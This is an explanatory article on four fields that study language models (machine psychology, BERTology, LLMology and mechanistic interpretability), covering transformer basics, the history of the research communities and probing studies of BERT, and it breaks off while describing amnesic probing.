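# Machine psychology, BERTology, LLMology and mechanistic interpretability: four ways of studying language models

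## What the four fields study and what their names mean

Machine psychology, BERTology, LLMology and mechanistic interpretability are names for research on neural language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These fields study how existing models behave and what happens inside them, while most work on language models aims to build better ones or put them to use. Some researchers in the four fields give a model tests that psychologists wrote for people and record its answers. Others trace the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer.

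### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs probabilities for missing or upcoming words. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

The text must first be converted into numbers. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". A model's vocabulary generally contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens, and each has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the computation that follows.

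Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of usually 10 to 100 layers. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, which starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads that list and adds to its numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer contains a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time, and several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another.

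For a given position *i*, an attention head computes a list of numbers *v*ⱼ, the value, for each position *j* that it can draw on. It then mixes the values:

*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the share of position *j* in the mix, and the shares add up to one. The head computes a "query" at *i* and a "key" at *j*, and the better they match, the larger the share. It then transforms the mix and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. In "The girl who had three dogs plays accordion", an example from Chang and Bergen's survey, the verb has to agree with "girl" and not with the closer noun "dogs". To predict "plays", a model needs information from the position of "girl" at a later position, and attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that can move it there.

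After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, software picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence without asking it a question.

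Once training has ended, weights stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ with every input. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and more than 100 million weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Chang and Bergen report that models at the time of their survey usually had between 100 million and 500 billion weights.

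Training begins with pre-training on a huge collection of text. The model predicts a token, and the procedure slightly adjusts all the weights so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions 11.2 trillion for one recent model, SmolLM3. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something more useful. Developers may train it on good answers written by people, or reward it for the kinds of answer that people prefer. When a psychologist tests a chatbot, the answers reflect post-training as well as the original text.

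BERT and the GPT models differ in what they predict. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in blanks. During training, a special marker replaces roughly 15 percent of the tokens, and the model predicts each missing token from the words on both sides of it, as in "The ___ walked." GPT-type models continue text, using only the preceding words to predict the next one, such as "walked" after "The dog". Engineers typically add a small classifier to BERT and train it again for one job, such as detecting spam. A GPT-type model needs no such preparation, so anyone can type in a question or a whole questionnaire and read the continuation. Chang and Bergen connect this ease of use with a shift in research after 2020, away from BERT and towards behavioural studies of GPT-type models.

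### Why the weights are not an explanation

If a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone can compute exactly what the model will do with any given text. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott's essay *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023), which also proposes the name LLM-ology, discusses why such a model might still be called a black box. Given the input "I like my coffee with cream and ____", a researcher can inspect every artificial neuron in every layer and work out that the model assigns a higher probability to "sugar" than to "salt", and to "salt" than to "soap". But this doesn't give a general account of how the model handles sentences of this kind, or explain why training produced weights that handle them that way. Trott compares an explanation to a map, which is useless if it reproduces the territory atom by atom.

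On the blog *Made of Bugs*, Nelson Elhage, first author of "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", compares a model to a compiled program whose source code is missing. A researcher can trace its execution step by step, but wants an algorithm that a person can understand and use to predict what the program will do.

The companies behind the leading commercial systems rarely publish everything about them. When they withhold a model's weights, other researchers can study only its inputs and outputs.

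### The four names

BERTology is the oldest of the names and began as something of a joke. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) wrote the first survey of the field, *A Primer in BERTology*, which covers more than 150 studies of BERT. They observed that BERT clearly worked well but that it was much less clear why, which made it hard to improve the design except by trial and error. BERTologists wanted to find out what BERT had learned about language and the world, where in the network that knowledge was stored, and how much of the network could be removed. They gave the model blanks to fill in, examined its attention weights, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property such as part of speech from the activations. One study in the survey found that BERT could supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses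 are bigger than people.

Mechanistic interpretability has a more demanding goal, which Elhage and colleagues define as trying to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Safety was a large part of their motive, because developers and users keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, in models that finished training years earlier. The researchers started with toy models of at most two layers and left out the feedforward networks, which they had much less success in understanding.

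Their simplest case, a transformer with no layers, gives an idea of what would count as success. The model converts the current token into its embedding (multiplication by a matrix *W*_E) and converts the embedding into scores for the next token (multiplication by *W*_U). The product *W*_U*W*_E is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Since nothing in this model can carry information between positions, the table can at best record which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads, the model can also use patterns with a gap, in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. These descriptions hold for every text the model could receive, a generality that the coffee example lacked. Elhage and colleagues stressed that they remained a very long way from anything similar for a full-sized model. Other researchers use the word "mechanistic"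 more loosely, and its proper meaning is in dispute.

Machine psychology studies how language models behave, without examining their internals. Hagendorff (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, proposed the name for studies that treat language models as participants in psychology experiments originally designed for humans. Hagendorff calls the perspective behaviourist, since researchers vary the prompt (the text they give the model) and look for regularities in the output. The argument for this approach is that the human brain is opaque too, and psychologists have spent decades learning to study it through language. Questionnaires can be used directly, as can many tasks in which the experimenter observes behaviour, from moral dilemmas to tests of reasoning. Benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research, also score a model's output, but mainly to help developers raise the score, whereas machine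 psychologists are as interested in characteristic errors as in correct answers.

Hagendorff and several co-authors rewrote the paper in 2024, and the new version covers at length how such experiments go wrong. Many studies had copied prompts word for word from published psychology papers or had tried only a handful of wordings, although a slight change of wording can alter a model's answer considerably. The paper also covers the psychology of learning. The algorithm used to train these models is public, but large models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, and nobody designed the procedure they use to do this.

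LLMology, or LLM-ology in Trott's spelling, is the broadest name. Trott defines it as a research programme on how large language models work "under the hood", and includes both the study of internal mechanisms and comparison with humans on classic psychological tasks. The behaviourist branch, whose counterpart in the study of humans is cognitive psychology, analyses outputs, ideally with carefully chosen inputs and a theory of what each possible response would mean. The internalist branch analyses activations and resembles neuroscience. Trott regards the two as complementary, since one researcher might find the limits of an ability by experiment and another might then look for the mechanism that produces it.

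Trott's defence is "cautious" because the objections to studying language models have some force. Findings about one model may not hold for its successor. Language models are tools and not natural things, so studying them might be no more worthwhile than running experiments on toaster ovens. And even the best studies explain only a small part of a model's behaviour. Trott accepts these criticisms as valid but answers that some people do understand toaster ovens, whereas nobody can say how a language model's training produces the behaviour that surprises its users. Trott adds that models trained only on text can show how much a learner could get from language alone, which bears on old disputes about whether humans are born with knowledge of grammar. The objection about successors has been the hardest to overcome, since much of the early work concerns BERT or GPT-3, which developers replaced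 long ago.

Few researchers have adopted the name LLMology. A similar name, "GPT-ology", comes from the psychologist Desmond Ong. Ong's *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) uses it for research that draws conclusions about particular models, and separates such conclusions from claims about people. Suppose a model correctly judges which of two described events is more likely. A GPT-ologist concludes that this model can judge the likelihood of events. A cognitive scientist who uses the model as a computational model of human learning may conclude that statistics gathered from text are enough to acquire such knowledge. A third researcher may use the model's answers in place of human volunteers' answers, a practice known as silicon sampling, which Hagendorff had suggested calling "reverse machine psychology".

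The experiment is the same each time, but the conclusions need different support. Silicon sampling works only if the model's answers have the same distribution as real people's answers, which a test of the model's ability does not establish. Ong also notes that in arguments about learning, a model's success shows that its training was sufficient for the task, but its failure doesn't show what the task requires, because a better model trained in much the same way may succeed a year later.

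Two questions separate the fields fairly well: whether researchers look at behaviour or internals, and what they compare with humans.

| Field | Behaviour or internals? | What do researchers compare with humans? |
|---|---|---|
| BERTology | Mostly internals, with some fill-in-the-blank tests | The information in BERT's activations, against linguists' descriptions of human language |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Internals | Usually nothing; the aim is to find the model's own algorithm, human-like or not |
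| Machine psychology | Behaviour | The model's answers, against those of human participants |
| LLMology | Both | Answers, in the behaviourist branch; often nothing in the internalist branch |

The fields overlap, and a single paper can belong to several rows. Behavioural researchers are often interested in internals too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cognitive psychologists have always used patterns of error and judgements of similarity to infer hidden mental processes, and that the same methods work on a model. Internal evidence also varies in strength. In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence that a model's activations encode some information from evidence that the model uses it. They consider the second kind the strongest support for a claim about a model's abilities, and also the scarcest. To get it, researchers have to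 change the activations and see whether the output changes. This requires access to the weights, so most such evidence comes from small models and narrow tasks.

### Terms for judging a test

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait or ability it is meant to measure. Long, wordy problems weaken the construct validity of a mathematics exam, because a pupil may fail it through poor reading. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers need it for things like personality that they cannot measure directly. One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces that approach to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. AI researchers have been slow to take up construct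 validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53 percent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Contamination is the presence of a test, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items, which are hard to keep out because they are common in blog posts and teaching materials. Contamination can raise scores considerably. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers mixed three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks into a small model's training data. The model then averaged 53.3 percent on them, compared with 42.5 percent when it was trained on a similar amount of clean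 data. Famous psychology experiments are especially prone to contamination because textbooks and websites have retold them for decades.

Competence is having an ability, and performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction standard in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. Something like the second case happens with language models. A researcher can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, so a wrong answer to the question doesn't necessarily mean that the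 model hasn't learned the grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if the distinction applies to these systems at all, it is natural to look for competence in the probabilities and performance in the prompted answers. They urge researchers to use open models because a test that relies on prompting alone can miss what the probabilities would show.

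## How the research communities formed and why they clashed

One of the oldest experiments in the field compares the probabilities a model gives to "has studied" and "have studied". Researchers first ran it on recurrent networks, which were the most common neural language models before transformers but are rarely used now. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory, a list of numbers, after each word. The most successful design was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM that has reached "dogs" in "The girl who had three dogs plays accordion" cannot look back at "girl". If it gets the verb right, its memory must have kept the information that the subject was singular.

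### Linguists and recurrent networks

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Tal Linzen and colleagues measured how often LSTMs get such verbs wrong. They trained one network only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83 percent of cases. Another, a language model trained only to predict the next word, erred in 6.78 percent. Even simple models that saw only the nouns in each sentence did better than the language model, though they too had been trained to predict the verb's number. The gap between the two networks was wider on sentences with a misleading noun, like "dogs", between the subject and the verb. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach an LSTM this piece of grammar.

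That conclusion lasted about two years. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research, describes how Gulordava and colleagues (2018) gave LSTMs the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb. The networks had been trained only to predict the next word, yet they usually gave the correct form a higher probability in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They also did well on other kinds of agreement, such as between adjectives and nouns. Gulordava's team had taken its test sentences from Wikipedia. In the same year, Marvin and Linzen wrote their own sentences, including types that are rare in ordinary text, and found clear weaknesses. For example, LSTMs did poorly on "The farmer that the parents love swims".

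Most of the people who ran these experiments were computational linguists. Earlier language software had relied on concepts from linguistics, such as parts of speech, which designers built in by hand. Neural networks did without these built-in concepts and worked better, so the linguists had a professional interest in whether and how the networks had learned the same concepts by themselves. Much of the early analysis aimed to find out, according to Belinkov and Glass (2018) in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. They add that people were already asking such questions about neural networks before the revival of deep learning.

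The first meeting devoted to the subject was BlackboxNLP, a workshop held in October 2018 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. The organisers invited researchers who took ideas from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as from machine learning. The workshop received 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*).

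BERT appeared in the same year and became this community's main object of study. According to Trott, researchers had used the model in thousands of papers by 2020, and in some of them they tried to explain it. They trained probes, examined attention and searched for neurons that responded to particular concepts. They also criticized one another's methods. Several teams showed that a poorly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model.

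In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track at its annual conference. The organisers explained in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models becomes critical as researchers push for higher performance. The track was small, attracting 95 of the conference's 3,429 submissions, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). It accepted 29 of them, or 30.5 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for the whole conference, excluding papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without review.

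### A separate start in computer vision

Mechanistic interpretability began among researchers who studied image models. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles on the website Distill. They wanted to explain what the models' neurons do in terms of the weights that connect them. Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for this work.

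*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest history of what followed. Both had published in the older community, which they call NLP interpretability, so they write from one side, though they are often generous to the other. They explain that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to exclude saliency methods, which then dominated interpretability research on images. A saliency method marks the pixels that matter most to a model's answer, which might be the ears in a photograph the model labels "dog". It doesn't show what the model computed from those pixels, and by 2020 a number of studies had cast doubt on whether the marked pixels were the ones that mattered.

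Studying circuits was a real departure in computer vision. Language researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally, and most were already looking inside their models in other ways. But the two groups had little contact. In 2020, more than three times as many papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference.

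Some of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language with "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". The following year they described induction heads, attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Earlier studies of BERT had described heads with predictable behavior one by one, so explaining how heads interact was new to the linguists too.

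Many members of the community that grew up around this work came from outside natural language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether. They were often already convinced that language models might one day threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. The training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became a common way into the field from 2021, and effective altruism charities gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023, researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider alignment community opposed publication because they feared that a better understanding of the models would help companies build more dangerous ones.

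### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the community moved from images to language, the original contrast with saliency stopped being useful, and people began to use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses, two based on what researchers do and two based on who they are.

In its strictest sense, "mechanistic" refers to a causal mechanism, a regular process by which some variables in a system determine others. A mechanistic explanation in this sense has to show how intermediate steps inside the network cause its output. This rules out purely behavioural tests, which don't examine those steps, and probes used on their own, which cannot show that the model uses what they find.

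The 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on ROME, a method for editing a model, falls between the definitions. ROME relies on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. In the same year, Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, wrote a popular guide to the field. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to the ROME paper, but he placed ROME itself outside the field.

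| Sense | What it covers | Does ROME count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a model by causal mechanisms inside it | Yes, since patching tests causes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | Not according to Nanda's guide |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI models, especially language models | Yes |

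Nanda did not offer a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and its taste in research. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell from a paper's methods whether the label applies. Some specialists in causality want a definition stricter than any in the table, one that requires a complete causal path from a model's input to its output. That would exclude induction heads, which are only part of such a path, and most of the field's early work. Researchers in the mechanistic community now also use methods related to saliency that the name originally excluded.

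### The complaints of 2023

When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, the older community found much of their work familiar. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a new paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". Jacob Andreas, another language model researcher, wrote on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were not new.

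The history of activation patching supports them. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that Nanda credited. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a reader could easily miss earlier work. The neglect also harmed the research itself. Sparse autoencoders, which became very popular in the mechanistic community in 2023, break a model's activations into many features, each meant to represent one recognisable thing. They can find a pattern in the activations that the model never uses, a problem the older community had already debated with probes, and researchers need separate causal experiments to rule this out.

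The newcomers had some excuse. They seldom saw the older researchers on their forums and could take this as a lack of interest, while many of the older researchers did not know that the forums existed. The ACL's rules on preprints, since relaxed, also discouraged people from attending its conferences. The newcomers also made contributions of their own. They more often used causal experiments to check whether an attention pattern mattered, and they took a particular interest in neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which had complicated earlier attempts to explain a model neuron by neuron. The charge of reinvention is therefore strongest for tools such as probing and patching, and weaker for the study of circuits. Nanda has conceded that the newcomers' efforts to take part in academic conferences did not extend to the tracks and workshops where the older researchers met.

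Many of those researchers nevertheless began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Some wanted to show that they were part of the new conversation. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list practical reasons, with some irony: students need supervisors, funders need people to fund, and the meetings have free pizza. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. These prospective students would have had more trouble finding a professor who avoided the term.

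### Where machine psychology came from

The experiments on verbs were one origin of the behavioural approach, since Linzen and Gulordava judged their networks entirely by output. In 2019, Iyad Rahwan and co-authors proposed a broader science of "machine behaviour", which would study AI systems of all kinds somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing what they do and in what surroundings. Language models were only a small part of that plan.

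GPT-3 made experiments from human psychology much easier to run on a language model, because researchers could type them in. In 2022 the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 well-known tasks on decision-making and reasoning, with mixed results. Trott and colleagues tested whether it kept track of what the characters in a story know, and found that it did to some extent, though less than people do. Researchers were already running such experiments when Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" in 2023.

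On the alignment forums, some writers practised what they called "LLM psychology". They talked with models at length and described the habits and characters they encountered, often with the safety of future systems in mind. Newspapers and social media were full of more casual examples, such as screenshots of ChatGPT praising the benefits of eating crushed glass. Trott found it hard to distinguish such demonstrations from behavioural research. In Trott's view, a screenshot can be informative, but people treat it as proof that a model has or lacks some general ability, usually without first deciding what would count as evidence.

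AI researchers have since come to cite psychology often. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,962 papers on language models from leading AI conferences and one journal, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. They found that 1,006, about a quarter, cited at least one work of psychology. A citation can be a passing mention, so the number of psychological experiments must be much smaller. Jiang and colleagues also warn that ideas change meaning when they move between the fields. "Attention" refers to different things in a transformer and in a person, and a researcher who equates varied output with creativity is using the word without the psychological theory behind it.

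### Objections to studying language models at all

All these communities face the objections that Trott raised against LLMology: language models change too fast, they are artefacts rather than natural kinds, and they are too complex to understand. Trott thought the objections were stronger together. If models are not interesting in themselves, it is hard to justify spending years on one that will soon be obsolete, especially when the work may fail.

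Trott's toaster-oven reply to the objection about artefacts also supports a more practical argument for studying language models. Companies are putting them into products that millions of people use. Those who want to release these products quickly will need a way to find out why one failed, and those who urge caution need evidence about what a model can and cannot do. Pointing out that a model is not a natural kind helps neither group. Trott did worry that such research might make building larger and more dangerous models seem respectable, and offered no solution.

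On complexity, Trott notes that cognitive science also explains only small parts of its subject, and people don't usually conclude that it should stop. Language model researchers even have an advantage over neuroscientists, since they can change any activation and run the model again. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that a simpler causal model can be faithful to the network at a higher level if changes to the simple model have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the network. Researchers don't yet know whether such simplifications exist for most of what a large model does.

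Research since 2016 provides a test of the objection that models change too fast. Claims that a kind of model cannot learn something have tended to prove wrong. A different experiment overturned the 2016 finding about next-word prediction, even though it still used LSTMs. Observations about how networks are organised have held up better. Researchers found that early layers tend to represent local features, first in image models and later in language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were found in both image models and BERT, and they remain a problem in current work.

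Methods have lasted longest. In 2013 researchers noticed that the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", is close to that of "queen". Researchers now steer large models in a similar way, by adding a list of numbers to the activations. The methods' faults have lasted too. In 2018 and 2019 researchers found that probes could extract information from random numbers. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a challenge to re-examine published results, partly because probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Someone who studied BERT in 2019 would have known to test these methods on an untrained network, even though they would have learned little about the abilities of a 2026 model.

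### How far the communities had merged by 2026

The same challenge is a sign that the old dispute had eased. Its references include two LessWrong posts alongside papers from ACL conferences, one of them Nanda's from the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics, next to older interests such as the linguistic properties of word representations. Belinkov was still among the organisers of the ninth edition, scheduled for October in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

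The mechanistic community has run its own workshop since 2024. The second edition, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew over 600 people, about as many as had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP seven years earlier. For the third, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function". This definition is far broader than reverse-engineering and would cover nearly everyone at BlackboxNLP. In their announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers also welcomed unfinished work and papers that the main conference had already accepted.

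In Seoul, the main dispute on the programme had shifted from who had invented what to "ambitious" versus "pragmatic" approaches, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the day around that debate. Ambitious researchers still hope to reverse-engineer a network's computations, the field's original goal. Pragmatic researchers will use any method of looking inside a model, including probes, if it helps them understand or predict what the model does.

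Cognitive scientists remained more separate from both groups. A new workshop at NeurIPS 2025, *CogInterp*, tried to bring them together with interpretability researchers. It focused on the level between behavioural tests and neurons, where the steps by which a model reasons or interprets a sentence are described in the terms psychologists use for people. The organisers observed that AI researchers had not yet widely adopted cognitive science's tools for inferring such steps from behaviour, and attributed this partly to "the separation between the fields and communities".

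## Looking for grammar inside BERT

BERTology's best-known claim is that BERT repeats the steps of older language software. Before neural networks became standard, engineers often analysed text in stages, called the classical NLP pipeline. One program labelled each word with its part of speech, and another worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence (parsing). Further programs picked out the names of people, places and organisations, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Mary" and "she" (coreference). Nobody built these stages into BERT, which learned mainly by filling in blanks. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) investigated whether BERT had developed them anyway or was just very good at summarising which words occur together.

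### Probing BERT layer by layer

Tenney and colleagues took sentences that linguists had labelled by hand and ran them through BERT with its weights frozen, so BERT could not learn any grammar from the experiment. They kept the vector (the list of numbers) for each token at each layer, trained a probe to predict the linguists' labels from those vectors, and tested it on new sentences. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", a probe for semantic roles might receive the vectors for "join" and "the board" and have to label the board as the thing being joined. The probe gets no vectors for the other words, so BERT's attention heads must have carried any information it picks up about the rest of the sentence into the vectors it does get.

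Each probe receives a mixture of all the layers. Layer *k* has a share *s*ₖ in the mixture, the shares add up to one, and training sets them along with the rest of the probe. The shares then give a centre of gravity for each task:

centre of gravity = Σₖ *k* *s*ₖ

A probe that drew half its mixture from layer 4 and half from layer 8 would have a centre of 6. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers, and the embeddings count as layer 0, so a probe that drew equally on every layer would have a centre of 12. In that model the centre was 11.7 for parts of speech, 13.1 for phrases, 13.8 for grammatical links between words, 13.2 for names, 13.6 for semantic roles and 15.8 for coreference. Parts of speech come first and coreference last, as in the pipeline, but the centres for the other four tasks are less than one layer apart.

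Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, giving the first one only the embeddings and each later one an extra layer. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improved the score, to get an "expected layer" for the task. They concluded that the tasks appear in the order of the pipeline: parts of speech, parsing, names, semantic roles, coreference. The two measures gave quite different depths, however. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the shares in the mixture were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that a probe can guess the easy cases from shallow cues in the early layers and needs later layers for the hard ones.

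Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a team. By layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, which is its semantic role. The probe for names first labelled it a place and changed the label to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information. A strict pipeline can't do this, because each program finishes before the next one starts.

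### Finding a tree in the vectors

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" and "was" are one link apart, because the chef is the one out of food. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the vectors.

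If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors of two words, their structural probe computes

squared distance = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by a matrix *B*, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training looks for a single *B* that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances across a large collection of parsed sentences. The probe uses a matrix because BERT's vectors contain much besides grammar, which *B* can discard.

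In "Dogs often bark", both "dogs" and "often" depend on "bark". Suppose that the vectors had only three numbers, with made-up values of (1, 0, 4) for "dogs", (0, 1, 3) for "often" and (0, 0, 1) for "bark", and that training has produced a *B* that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. The difference between the vectors for "dogs" and "bark" is (1, 0, 3). *B* turns it into (1, 0), so the squared distance is 1² + 0² = 1.

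| Pair of words | Squared distance without *B* | Squared distance with *B* | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, often | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs, bark | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| often, bark | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Without *B*, the closest pair is "dogs" and "often", which the tree does not link. With *B*, joining the words at distance 1 gives the correct tree. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and the distances are never exact, so the software connects all the words with the shortest set of links it can find.

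Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older model built from LSTMs, but not for simpler baselines. The trees were only approximate. In a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, even when Hewitt gave the verb the wrong form. But it also attached "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. Hewitt cautioned that a probe can show that a model encodes something in a form this probe can extract, which is not quite the same as showing that the model has learned it.

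### Is the grammar in BERT or in the probe?

A probe is also a trained model, and it learns from the same labels that researchers hope to find in BERT. Given enough examples, a powerful probe could learn to tag parts of speech by itself, using BERT's vectors only to identify each word. High accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than grammatical information in the vectors.

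Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and the only way to get them right is to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as

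selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried it on ELMo. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds the numbers in a vector, tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly and scored 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task (97.3 percent) but 92.8 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the same kind of network did slightly better on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3). Researchers had been using such networks as probes at least as often as linear ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity for parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

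Earlier studies had found that parts of speech could be read more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also scored higher on the first layer, with 97.2 percent against 96.6, but its selectivity there was lower, at 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. On an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the probe scored 96.3 percent, almost as high as on the trained second layer, though with a selectivity of 20.6. Small differences in accuracy between layers, like those behind the pipeline claim, could therefore have causes other than grammar.

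Selectivity is an imperfect measure because success on a control task depends not only on the probe but also on how clearly the vectors identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Tiago Pimentel and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that BERT cannot add information to a sentence by processing it. Whatever a probe finds was already in the words, and BERT can at most make it easier to extract. Even with a perfect control, a probe would not show whether BERT uses this information. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the model.

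### Erasing a property from the model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a causal test, like activation patching, by removing a grammatical property from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors, then removed the vectors' components along the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

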